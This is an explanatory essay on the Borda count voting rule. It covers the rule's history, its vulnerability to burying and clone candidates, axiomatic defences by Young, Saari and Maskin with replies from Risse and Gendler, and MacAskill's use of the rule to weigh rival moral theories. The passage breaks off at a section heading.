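# The Borda count: how it works, its defenders and critics, and its use under moral uncertainty

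## How does the Borda count work, and what can upset its result?

The Borda count is a rule for combining many people's rankings into one. Each voter ranks the options from best to worst, an option gets one point for every option that a voter places below it, and the option with the most points wins. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French naval officer and mathematician, who proposed it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris to fix the faults of ordinary elections. Slovenia uses it to fill two seats in its parliament, and variants of it decide sports awards and the Eurovision Song Contest. Outside elections, the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a version for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, and a common method of training AI systems on human preferences turns out to rank answers by their Borda scores.

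### Points, and the votes behind them

The Borda count is a positional rule, meaning that it gives fixed points for each place in a ranking. The most familiar positional rule is plurality voting, which gives one point for a first place and none for any other. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, describes another in the Pacific state of Nauru, where a first place earns 1 point, a second 1/2, a third 1/3, and so on.

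With n options, the Borda count gives n − 1 points for a first place, n − 2 for a second, and so on to 0 for the last. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda defended these equal steps by arguing that if a voter ranks A above B and B above C, we have no reason to think the voter puts B nearer to A than to C, so the two gaps should count equally. Reilly finds this unconvincing, since a voter may well care more about the gap between a first and a second choice than about the gap between a fifth and a sixth. But he adds that the shrinking steps used in Nauru are in some ways just as arbitrary. A ranked ballot doesn't record the size of the gaps, so any set of points has to assume something about them.

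The same totals come out of a quite different procedure. Suppose that the voters, instead of ranking everything at once, vote on each pair of options separately. The options below x on a ballot are exactly the ones that x would beat in that voter's eyes, so x's points from the ballot equal the pairwise votes which that voter would give it. Adding up over all voters:

Borda score of x = the sum, over every other option y, of the number of voters who rank x above y.

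Borda proved for three candidates that ranked ballots and separate pairwise votes give the same result, and remarked that this holds for any number. He preferred ranked ballots only because separate votes soon become a nuisance (ten candidates would need 45 of them). Stefansson notes in *Borda's method applied* that chess tournaments use the pairwise version to pick their best player. If a voter ranks two options equal, each can get half a point, as in a drawn chess game.

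However, the score adds up an option's votes across contests rather than counting its wins, so an option that wins one contest by a landslide and narrowly loses another can outscore one that narrowly wins both.

### Borda's 21 voters

Borda's example has 21 voters and three candidates.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

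Plurality voting elects A, with 8 first places against 7 for B and 6 for C, but 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. Head to head, A loses to both B and C, and C beats B, each time by 13 votes to 8. Adding up each candidate's votes in these contests gives Borda scores of 8 + 8 = 16 for A, 13 + 8 = 21 for B and 13 + 13 = 26 for C, which reverses the plurality ranking. Borda's own totals were 37, 42 and 47, each 21 higher, because he gave one point for a last place instead of none. He compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

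Candidate C is now called a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option in head-to-head comparisons. The term honours the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician in the same Academy and a critic of Borda's rule. There may be no Condorcet winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Barnett notes in *The French Connection* that Borda did not comment on C's having beaten every other candidate. Borda's rule selected the Condorcet winner here, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

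Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman and philosopher, described such a count centuries before Borda, in *De concordantia catholica* (1433/34), as a way of electing the king. Hägele and Pukelsheim, who worked out how his system would have behaved, write that it was never used. Borda may also have thought of the rule later than he said. It is variously dated to 1770 and 1781, because a footnote in his memoir dates its ideas to 16 June 1770 and the memoir appears in the Academy's volume for 1781. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, reports that no historian has found a trace of the 1770 presentation. According to the minutes, Borda read the memoir on 21 July 1784, a week after Condorcet announced his own book on voting. Condorcet, who edited the Academy's proceedings as its secretary, then inserted the memoir into the 1781 volume, which was running three years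 late and still at press.

According to Barnett, the Academy began using the Borda count in its own elections in 1795, on the advice of the historian and statesman Pierre Daunou. Napoleon, whom the members had elected by this method, asked for a review in March 1800, and in his 1801 report Daunou argued against the rule he had recommended. It is less clear whether the Academy then dropped the rule entirely. Barnett says it kept the Borda count for some kinds of election, whereas Stefansson says it used the rule from 1796 to 1803 and that Napoleon got it abolished.

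### One result, two explanations

A much smaller election illustrates the critics' worry. Three voters rank A > B > C and two rank B > A > C. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the two voters change their ballots to B > C > A, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

| Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × A > B > C, 2 × B > A > C | 8 | 7 | 0 |
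| 3 × A > B > C, 2 × B > C > A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

A had won by 8 to 7. Now B wins by 7 to 6, although no voter has changed sides between A and B.

One explanation is burying, which means ranking a strong rival lower than one really does, to help one's favourite. The two supporters of B do not think A is worse than C, but they rank A last because it is the main threat to B. Each of them lowers A's score by a point by doing this. If only one of them did it, A and B would tie at 7, which that voter would still prefer to certain defeat if a coin toss settled ties. A remains the Condorcet winner throughout, and a majority of three out of five voters ranks A first. B still wins by 7 points to 6, because it gets 5 votes against C and 2 against A, while A gets only 3 against each rival.

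In the other explanation, everyone votes honestly. With only A and B running, A wins by 3 to 2. Then C, a near-copy of B, enters the race, and all five voters rank it just below B. B and C are clones, options so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. All five voters give B an extra point for ranking above C, but only A's three supporters give A one, so B wins by 7 to 6.

Nobody can tell from the final ballots which of these happened, so no correction based only on the ballots can undo the burying in the first story without also overruling two honest voters in the second. Daunou identified the underlying problem in 1801. In the passage that Barnett translates, he objected that two candidates' totals vary with the number of their competitors and with where voters place them. In modern terms, the Borda count violates the economist Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives,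 which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each voter ranks those two.

Clones have the opposite effect under plurality voting, where they take votes from each other. B and C in the 21-voter example are clones, since every voter ranks A either above both or below both. Without C, B would beat A by 13 to 8, but with C in the race, those 13 votes split 7 to 6 and A wins. The Borda count avoids this because a ballot can support both B and C, but it overcorrects, since adding a similar candidate helps the best-placed one in the group. Parties therefore have a reason to nominate as many candidates as they can. Even in Nauru, where the points fall faster and weaken this effect, the member of parliament Roland Kun has described factions running "buffer candidates" with no hope of winning, to lower the totals of their main competitors.

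Borda asked how large a share of first places a plurality winner, A, needs to be sure of also winning on the full rankings. In the worst case for A, everyone who does not rank A first ranks A last, and all of A's supporters put the same rival second. With n candidates, A then needs more than (n − 1)/n of the first places, which is two thirds for three candidates and three quarters for four. The second row of the table above shows this worst case, and A's three fifths fall short of two thirds.

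Each added copy of a candidate lets that candidate overcome a larger majority, and enough copies can overcome any majority short of unanimity. Suppose that 90 voters out of 100 rank A first and 10 rank B first. If nine copies of B join the race, and everyone ranks them directly below B, then A gets 90 × 10 = 900 points. B gets 10 points for beating A on 10 ballots and 9 × 100 = 900 for beating its copies on every ballot, so it wins with 910. In a real election, voters would disagree about the order among B and its copies, which would split the gain among them, and someone would presumably question the presence of ten such similar candidates.

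Burying has a check that cloning lacks, because the other side can do it too. In an example with 100 voters, 47 rank A > B > C, 45 rank B > A > C, and 8 put C first, half of them with A second and half with B. Honest ballots give A 143 points, B 141 and C 16. If the supporters of A and B all bury each other's candidate below C, A gets 98 points, B 94 and C 108, so C wins even though 92 voters think it the worst candidate. Whether the threat of this outcome keeps voters honest or makes the outcome more likely depends on how well each side can guess what the other will do.

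### How easily can voters manipulate it?

Almost any voting rule can be manipulated to some extent. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a rule picks a single winner from ranked ballots, and at least three options can win, then either one voter is a dictator or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting a preference. Critics therefore cannot fault the Borda count merely because voters can sometimes manipulate it. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) stresses that the theorem shows little about how often such situations arise or how hard they are to recognise. Rules may differ a great deal in both respects.

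The best-documented political case comes from the Pacific republic of Kiribati. From 1979 to 2002, its members of parliament used a form of the Borda count to choose the candidates for president, and the public then elected one of them by plurality vote. Each member ranked four names, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the top four went forward. In 1991 there were eight names from four groups. Reilly, drawing on a study by Howard Van Trease, recounts how the government and a group of independents agreed to swap preferences and give their remaining points to candidates with little chance. Teburoro Tito, the popular leader of the opposition, and Tewareka Tentoa, who led another group, had strong first-place support from their own followers but almost no support from anyone else, and neither reached the presidential ballot.

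Kiribati's version made the manoeuvre easier than the standard Borda count would have. A member who ranks all eight candidates gives no points to only one of them, but a member who ranked four could give nothing to four rivals at once. The manoeuvre otherwise worked as it did in the five-voter case, and here it settled who could become president.

Slovenia offers weaker evidence. The Electoral Reform Society's *Borda Count* lists among the rule's present uses the election of two of the country's ninety members of parliament, one for the Italian minority and one for the Hungarian. By one account, Slovenia chose the rule in the hope of electing someone acceptable to every group within the minority rather than an extremist. However, only about 42 per cent of voters rank a second candidate. A voter who ranks only one withholds points from all the others, and when most voters do this, the count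 becomes more like a plurality vote. Some may do it strategically, but others may know only one candidate, so the figure is a better measure of incomplete ballots than of strategic voting.

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) tested eight single-winner voting rules on the same simulated elections, which it generated in three ways. The Borda count was among the four rules most vulnerable to strategic voting. The least vulnerable was instant-runoff voting (the Hare rule), which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Plurality voting was the most vulnerable to compromising, a tactic in which voters raise an acceptable front-runner above their true favourite. It also gave losing candidates the strongest reason to withdraw, as expected, since similar candidates split the vote under plurality.

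Green-Armytage asked how often opportunities for strategic voting exist, while Holliday and colleagues asked whether a voter with partial information could learn to use them. They studied committees of 5 to 21 people choosing among 3 to 6 candidates, with a single manipulator. They trained neural networks to pick the ranking this voter should submit, given numerical scores for how much the voter liked each candidate and one of six kinds of partial information about the electorate. They trained over 100,000 networks of 26 sizes across eight voting rules. They measured each network by the voter's average gain over honest voting, as a share of the difference between the voter's scores for their favorite and least favorite candidates.

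The Borda count resisted manipulation poorly. The networks could exploit it knowing only which candidate in each pair had a majority, and smaller networks could do this than were needed against Stable Voting, a recent rule that always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Instant-runoff voting resisted well when information was limited, although a manipulator who knows every ballot can gain a lot by manipulating it. Minimax and Split Cycle, which also elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, were the hardest to manipulate overall. But electing the Condorcet winner was not enough to protect a rule. Black's rule, which does so when it can and otherwise uses the Borda count, seemed to share the Borda count's weakness.

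The kind of information also mattered. With six candidates, knowing how many first places each one had was almost useless for manipulating the Borda count. A manipulator needs head-to-head figures, which members of a small committee may learn in conversation but ordinary opinion polls of a large electorate seldom supply. The experiment also leaves out retaliation, because every other voter in it is honest. It measures one voter's incentive to manipulate, and the 100-voter example above shows how different the result can be when everyone acts on that incentive.

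When someone pointed out to Borda that voters could put their favourite's strongest competitor last, he reportedly answered, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." Barnett takes the remark from a 1919 biography. This defence limits the rule to settings where voters have little to gain by lying, such as a panel of judges with no stake in the result. It also doesn't address clones, which can change the result even when every voter is honest.

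The mathematician Donald Saari, the rule's most prominent modern champion, wrote in a 1994 passage quoted by Reilly that the Borda count minimises "the likelihood that a small group can successfully manipulate the outcome". He was comparing it with other positional rules, and an example with three options makes his claim plausible. Suppose that a first place is worth 1 point, a second s and a third 0, and that A and B are nearly level. A voter who ranks A > B > C gives A a lead over B of 1 − s, and can raise it to 1 by ranking B last, a gain of s. A voter who ranks C > A > B gives A a lead of s, and can raise it to 1 by ranking A first, a gain of 1 − s. Under plurality, where s is 0, the first voter can gain nothing but the second can gain a full point. Under the Borda count, where s is 1/2, each can gain half a point. Any other value of s would let one of them gain more.

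So more voters have a chance to manipulate the result under the Borda count, but each has less influence over it. Saari's reply applies only to small groups, which excludes the two parliamentary blocs in Kiribati. It also doesn't cover instant-runoff voting or the Condorcet methods, since those are not positional rules. His reply seems to conflict with the results of Holliday and colleagues, who studied manipulation by a single voter and still class the Borda count as highly manipulable, if anything more so than plurality. Both findings can be true, because the networks' results measure how much a voter gains on average, while Saari's claim concerns how likely a small group is to change the winner.

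## Why do some theorists defend it, despite Arrow's theorem?

The Borda count breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but Arrow's own theorem makes this look less damning. The theorem, which he published in 1950 and 1951, concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, possibly with ties. Arrow proved that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

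- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a group ranking whatever rankings the voters submit.
- The Pareto principle: if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no voter whose preferences always become the group's, regardless of what the others think.
- IIA: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x and y.

The Borda count satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except IIA, which it broke in the five-voter case when B overtook A. But the economist Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, points out that virtually every rule in use satisfies the other three conditions and therefore breaks IIA. Plurality voting and instant-runoff voting both break it. Voting on each pair separately satisfies IIA, but the majorities can form a cycle, which leaves no group ranking.

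So violating independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is not by itself a reason to prefer another rule. Some defenders of the Borda count also argue that it has a combination of virtues that no other rule has, and others argue that IIA stops a rule from using information it ought to use.

### Young's four axioms

In 1974 the mathematician Peyton Young found a set of conditions that only the Borda count satisfies. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, list them:

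- Neutrality: if the options swap names, the result changes only by the same swap.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters each rank x at least as high as y, so does the combined group, and strictly higher if either group does.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the result is that voter's ranking.
- Cancellation: if every head-to-head vote is a tie, all the options tie. (MacAskill also uses this condition, in his argument about moral theories.)

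Young proved the result for the choice of winners, and Nitzan and Rubinstein extended it to the full ranking in 1981.

Young showed in 1975 that any rule that satisfies consistency and treats all voters and all options alike must be positional. Cancellation then determines how many points each place gets. Suppose that a first place is worth 1 point, a second s and a third 0, and that one voter ranks A > B > C and another C > B > A. Every head-to-head vote is 1 to 1, so cancellation requires all three options to tie. A and C get 1 point each and B gets 2s, so s has to be 1/2. Borda had defended equal steps with a guess about how voters feel, but here they follow from cancellation. Faithfulness excludes rules that give the most points to the last place, or no points to anyone.

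But consistency is a strong demand, as Maskin says, and supporters of Condorcet have good reason to resist it.

### Condorcet's 81 voters

Condorcet's best-known example against Borda has 81 voters.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner, but B wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101. B also beats A under every other positional rule that gives more points for first place than for second, because both have 11 last places but B has 39 first places to A's 31.

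The Borda count can put a Condorcet winner second, as it does here, but never last. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each of its contests, so its Borda score is always above the average, which is 81 here. An option that loses every contest always scores below the average. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), which describes a recent swing towards the rule, credits Saari with observing that no other positional rule always ranks a Condorcet winner above an option that loses every contest.

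Saari thinks that Condorcet's example actually supports Borda. Among the 81 voters are ten who rank A > B > C, ten who rank B > C > A and ten who rank C > A > B. These 30 voters form ten groups of three, and within each group every option comes first, second and third once. Saari treats such a balanced cycle as a tie and removes it. He also removes three voters who form the reverse cycle, A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C. Of the 48 voters left, 20 rank A > B > C and 28 rank B > A > C, so all of them put C last and B leads A by 8 votes. The removed voters preferred A to B by 21 to 12, a margin of 9, which is why A has a majority of 1 over B among all 81 voters.

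Young's consistency condition gives a reason to accept this move. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the 33 removed ballots unchanged as a group, so a rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally must rank the three options as tied on those ballots. By consistency, adding tied ballots to the other 48 cannot change the winner, so B must win.

So no rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and always ranks the Condorcet winner first can be consistent in Young's sense, even if it uses Borda scores. The Baldwin rule, for instance, drops the option with the lowest Borda score, recounts the rest and repeats. It never drops a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner's score is always above average. With Condorcet's voters, it drops C and then elects A by 41 to 40. Goto and Nakada prove that no rule in a family that includes Baldwin's is consistent. In their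 proof, adding twelve voters whose rankings form a balanced cycle to six others reverses the order of the top two options.

### Saari's decomposition

Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, extends the idea to every possible set of ballots on three options. He splits each set into four components. The first consists of equal numbers of all six rankings and affects no result. The second consists of balanced cycles, which change head-to-head votes but have no effect on any positional rule's ranking. The third comes from pairs of opposite rankings, such as A > B > C and C > B > A, which don't change head-to-head margins but make positional rules disagree. In the fourth, all positional rules and all head-to-head votes agree. According to Saari, the Borda count is the only positional rule whose ranking depends only on the fourth component.

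An example in the same paper has 114 voters: 33 rank A > B > C, 25 rank B > A > C, 25 rank C > A > B, 17 rank C > B > A and 14 rank B > C > A. A is the Condorcet winner, B wins the Borda count and C wins under plurality voting. The table shows what happens when we cancel ballots by hand.

| Ballots | First places (A, B, C) | A against B | B's Borda lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 114 | 33, 39, 42 | 58–56 | 12 |
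| Without 14 balanced cycles | 19, 25, 28 | 30–42 | 12 |
| Without 28 opposite pairs as well | 2, 14, 0 | 2–14 | 12 |

Removing the cycles eliminates A's majority over B but does not change the gaps in first-place votes. Removing the opposite pairs then eliminates C's plurality lead. B's Borda lead over A stays at 12 points throughout, and by the end B wins under all three methods. *Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes* (Saari 2000) gives a theory of this kind for any number of options.

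Saari also uses the cycles to criticise IIA. In a balanced cycle of three voters, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. The same totals could come from one voter with A > B > C, one with C > B > A, and a third who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who looks only at the totals for each pair cannot tell whether the voters all have coherent rankings. In a 2003 article in the journal *Ethics*, Saari wrote that majority voting produces a cycle because "it is trying to meet the needs of nonexistent cyclic voters". He calculated that 80 per cent of the electorates that could produce such totals support a cyclic outcome.

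Saari argues that Arrow required voters to have coherent rankings and then, through IIA, prevented rules from using that fact. His replacement for IIA lets the result for two options depend on how many others each voter ranks between them, as well as on which of the two each voter prefers. The Borda count satisfies this weaker condition because a voter who ranks x above y gives x a lead of one point, plus one for every option in between.

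### Risse's reply

In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, the philosopher Mathias Risse (2005) denies that Saari has found a neutral way to cancel ballots. Risse accepts that opposite rankings cancel, since removing such a pair takes one vote from each side of every head-to-head contest. But removing a balanced cycle takes two votes from one side and one from the other. Saari argues that no option has an advantage in such a cycle because each occupies each place once. Risse replies that this is persuasive only if the aim is to measure each option's standing, as the Borda count does.

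Risse instead aims to find the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. His preferred majority rule picks that ranking and gives the same results as Kemeny's rule. For Condorcet's 81 voters, it picks A > B > C, which agrees with 41 + 60 + 69 = 170 pairwise votes, compared with 169 for B > A > C.

His rule also provides a reply to the argument from consistency. The 33 voters in the cycles are evenly divided about the options, but they favour some rankings over others. A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B each get 54 of their pairwise votes, while the other three rankings, including B > A > C, get 45 each. If the group's task is to choose a ranking, these voters have a legitimate effect on the result. Condorcet's supporters therefore have a principled reason to reject Young's consistency. Risse concludes that both rules are reasonable and that neither side has an argument that should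 convert the other.

Risse also dismisses the point about cyclic voters because the Borda count requires rankings and so is undefined for them. Saari (2006) replies in *Which is better* that a Borda score is a sum of pairwise votes, so it can be calculated for a cyclic voter too, and the voter's preferences then cancel to a tie. He also complains that Risse gives the word "reasonable" little substance.

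Saari is right about the definition, but it weakens his earlier objection. If Borda scores depend only on pairwise totals, the Borda count cannot distinguish coherent voters from cyclic ones either. It produces a tie in both cases, although Saari said that a cycle was the appropriate outcome for most of the electorates that could produce those totals. So the disagreement is about how to interpret a cycle, and on that question Risse's reply seems to hold.

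### Maskin's theorem

Another defence is that the Borda count takes account of how strongly voters prefer one option to another. In a passage that Risse quotes, the philosopher Michael Dummett called it "a rough means of weighting preferences". If a voter ranks x above y with several options between them, that suggests a strong preference for x over y. Having more options on the ballot makes this measure less crude, so on this view adding an option should be able to change the result.

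Maskin makes this precise. He accepts that IIA has a good purpose, to prevent spoilers. Candidate C was a spoiler in Borda's 21-voter election, because B would have won the plurality vote if C had not run.

But IIA also rules out changes in the result that have nothing to do with vote splitting. Suppose that 45 voters out of 100 rank x > z > y and 55 rank y > x > z. The Borda count puts x ahead of y by 145 points to 110. If the 45 voters move z to the bottom, y wins by 155 to 145. Nobody ranked z first in either case, so z did not split anyone's first-place votes. Maskin's explanation is that the 45 voters seemed to prefer x to y more strongly when they placed z in between.

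To justify this inference, he imagines an observer with no advance information that distinguishes the options. For this observer, the values that a voter attaches to x, y and z are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels does not change the probabilities. Suppose the three values are 10, 7 and 0. The gap between x and y is 10 if z is in the middle, 3 if z is at the bottom and 7 if z is at the top. Under exchangeability, the same comparison applies to every possible set of values, so the expected gap between x and y is larger when z lies between them. The observer cannot infer anything more, including whether the gap is larger with z at the top or at the bottom.

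Maskin argues against simply asking voters how strongly they feel. We can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, he says, but there is no similar test of how strong the preference is. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two options.

His modified IIA therefore says that if every voter ranks x and y the same way in two elections, with the same number of options between them, the group must rank x and y the same way in both. He adds these axioms to it:

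- Unrestricted domain and neutrality, as above.
- Anonymity: it does not matter which voter submits which ballot.
- Positive responsiveness: if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x does not fall relative to y in the result, and a tie between them breaks in x's favour.
- Ranking consistency: if separate groups of voters all arrive at the same ranking without ties, its top option is also the sole top option for the groups combined.
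- Continuity: roughly, as the shares of voters change gradually, the result cannot switch from x above y to y above x without passing through a tie.

The theorem is that the Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies all of these conditions. The conditions imply the Pareto principle and nondictatorship. Instant-runoff voting satisfies every condition except modified IIA.

The balanced cycle shows why these conditions force equal steps, even though exchangeability implies only that one gap is larger than another. If a third of the voters rank x > y > z, a third y > z > x and a third z > x > y, then x and y must tie by symmetry. Two thirds of these voters place x one step above y, and one third place y two steps above x. Under modified IIA, nothing else about their ballots affects the comparison of x and y, so two one-step preferences must always balance one two-step preference, at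 least when all voters have rankings from this cycle. Maskin uses ranking consistency and continuity to extend the result to other sets of ballots.

### Clones and Gendler's rules

Maskin says that modified IIA is strong enough to rule out spoilers, but this depends on his narrow definition of a spoiler. Under that definition, C spoils the election for A if A beats B when everyone ranks C last, but B beats A once some voters move C to the top. Modified IIA prevents this because moving C from the bottom of a ballot to the top never puts it between A and B.

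A clone ranked just below its twin can change the winner. In the five-voter case, A wins when everyone ranks C last. If B's two supporters instead rank C just below B and ahead of A, B wins. No one ranks C first, so C is not a spoiler by Maskin's definition, and modified IIA allows the change.

The argument about intensity is also at its weakest here. If we know that C is a near-copy of B, then a ballot of B > C > A doesn't indicate an especially strong preference for B over A. Maskin defends exchangeability by assuming that society picks its voting rule before it knows what the options will be. But parties choose their nominees after they know the rule, and can add copies of their own candidate on purpose. Burying also weakens the argument about intensity, since the 45 voters who ranked z between x and y might have done so only to hurt y.

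Nor does modified IIA single out the Borda count without help. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other rules for three options that satisfy it along with unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and the Pareto principle. Maskin reproduces one of them. Let b₂ and b₁ be the shares of voters who rank x two places and one place above y, and b₋₂ and b₋₁ the shares who rank y above x by the same distances. The rule ranks x above y if

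(6 + b₂ + b₋₁)(2b₂ − b₋₁) + (6 + b₁ + b₋₂)(b₁ − 2b₋₂) > 0.

Gendler's rule would be the Borda count without the factors that begin with 6. These factors lie between 6 and 7, so they matter only in close contests. For example, suppose that 5 voters rank y > z > x, 3 rank x > z > y, 2 rank x > y > z and 2 rank z > x > y. Each option has a Borda score of 12, but Gendler's rule ranks y first, z second and x third.

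This rule satisfies all of Maskin's axioms except ranking consistency. Continuity excludes a different kind of rule, one that matches the Borda count except at certain exact ties. Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters rather than a finite number, and he leaves open how far the result holds for finite electorates. Some of Gendler's constructions work for finite electorates, provided there are enough voters.

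Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's consistency. Kemeny's rule, the Baldwin rule and instant-runoff voting all satisfy ranking consistency, so their supporters have little reason to object to it. They can still object to modified IIA by denying that the number of options a voter ranks between two others should count as evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other.

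## Can it settle a choice between rival moral theories?

Maskin treats a ranking as evidence of how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. Moral theories also rank options, but some may have no strengths of preference. MacAskill nevertheless proposed in 2016 to combine their rankings using a version of the Borda count. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord develop the proposal as part of a general account of how to act when one has some credence, or degree of belief, in several moral theories.

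### Why not take an average?

The book's default method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, and its expected value is the average over all the theories, weighted by one's credence in each. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence in a theory that scores option x at 5 and option y at 4, and 40 per cent in a theory that scores x at 1 and y at 4. The weighted average for x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and for y it is 4, so y is the better choice, even though the more likely theory favours x.

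This calculation requires a measure of how far apart the options are on each theory. Some theories provide one through their verdicts on gambles. If a theory holds that saving one person for certain is as good as a 50 per cent chance of saving two others, then on that theory the difference between saving nobody and saving one is as large as the difference between saving one and saving two. But an ordinal theory only ranks options. The book's example is Kant's ethics, on which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but there is no answer to which gap is larger. The numbers 100, 1 and 0 represent such a ranking as well as 2, 1 and 0 do, yet the average depends on which set we use. As the philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *Vive la Différence?*, a position in a ranking isn't the sort of thing one can multiply by a probability.

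The calculation also needs a common unit, which may be missing even when each theory has its own scale. Utilitarianism counts everyone's gains in well-being equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for the worse off. In the book's example, a drug would give each of two people nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If both people are 16, giving the drug to both instead of one adds 9 units for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian. If both are 64, it still adds 9 for the utilitarian but only about 0.54 for the prioritarian. Treating the added value as equal on both theories therefore makes one prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units at age 16 and about 16.5 at age 64.

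Several philosophers concluded that weighing moral theories against each other was hopeless, and some of them argued that people should follow the theory they think is most likely to be true.

### Theories as voters

MacAskill instead treats each theory as a voter and gives its ballot a weight equal to one's credence in the theory. In his main example, a judge, Julia, is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can find him guilty (A), call for a retrial (B), which makes a riot much less likely, or find him innocent (C).

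| Julia's credence | Theory | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | A form of utilitarianism | A > B > C |
| 34% | A form of common-sense morality | B > C > A |
| 31% | A deontological theory | C > B > A |

If Julia follows the theory she finds most likely, she will convict the man, although she has 65 per cent credence in theories that rank this option last. MacAskill's Borda Rule gives conviction (A) 35 × 2 = 70 points, a retrial (B) 35 + 34 × 2 + 31 = 134 and acquittal (C) 34 + 31 × 2 = 96. Under this rule, she should call for a retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

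In the official version, an option's score under a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. Without ties, this gives the same order as counting only the options ranked below. When a theory ranks options equal, its scores still add up to zero, so ties do not change its total points.

Julia's case is a good argument against following one's favourite theory, but it doesn't favour the Borda Rule over Condorcet methods, because the retrial is also the Condorcet winner. It beats a guilty verdict by 65 to 35 and an acquittal by 69 to 31.

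### More credence, worse result

MacAskill and his co-authors require that if someone becomes more confident in a theory, and proportionally less confident in all the others, the result should not get worse according to that theory. They reject Condorcet methods because these can violate that requirement. In their example, Jane, a military commander, must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go moderately armed (C) or go heavily armed (D). She has some credence in each of five moral theories, and then hears new arguments for the last one.

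| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 5/16 | 5/20 | A > B > C > D |
| T2 | 3/16 | 3/20 | D > A > B > C |
| T3 | 3/16 | 3/20 | D > A > C > B |
| T4 | 4/16 | 4/20 | B > C > D > A |
| T5 | 1/16 | 5/20 | C > D > B > A |

The Simpson–Kramer method, a Condorcet method, picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. It first picks D, which loses to C by 10 to 6. After Jane becomes more confident in T5, it picks B, which loses to both A and D by 11 to 9, even though T5 ranks B below D. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method can fail in this way.

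Under the Borda Rule, A scores 27, B 26, C 19 and D 24 before the change, in sixteenths. Afterwards A scores 27, B 30, C 31 and D 32, in twentieths. The winner changes from A, which T5 ranks last, to D, which it ranks second. (The book's footnote gives B 29, C 28 and D 30, because it weights T5 by 4 instead of 5. The correct scores put C ahead of B.) The Borda Rule can't fail the way Simpson–Kramer does, because extra weight on a ballot that ranks x above y always adds more to x's score than to y's.

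The argument is stronger here than in politics, because people often change their minds about ethics, while an electorate seldom gains a block of identical voters. However, it supports any positional rule that gives more points for a higher place. To single out the Borda Rule, the book adds Young's cancellation condition, with credences in place of votes.

### Is there a hidden scale?

If someone is evenly divided between a theory that ranks A > B > C and one that ranks C > B > A, cancellation makes all three options tie. A cautious person might prefer B, which neither theory ranks last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference is a kind of risk aversion, and that someone who should be neutral about risk when maximising expected choiceworthiness should be neutral here too.

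But neutrality about risk doesn't imply a tie. If each theory gave its favourite option 10, B 9 and its least favourite 0, B would average 9 and the others 5, so someone neutral about risk would choose B. If each theory gave B only 1, they would avoid it. The options would tie if B were halfway between the other two on both theories, but a merely ordinal theory only ranks options, without any distances between them, so B can't be halfway.

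Tarsney (2017) makes this a general objection in *Rationality and Moral Risk*. In an election, equal steps between ranks may be a fair guess at how strongly voters prefer one option to another. But if a theory has no such strengths of preference, Tarsney sees no reason why an option ranked third from last should get exactly twice as many points as one ranked second from last. He considers the Borda Rule arbitrary unless ordinal theories have hidden strengths of preference after all.

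MacAskill can answer that the equal steps between ranks follow from cancellation and aren't an estimate of anything. This answers the charge of arbitrariness only for people who find cancellation plausible in itself, because the appeal to neutrality about risk doesn't support cancellation.

### Two ways to flick a switch

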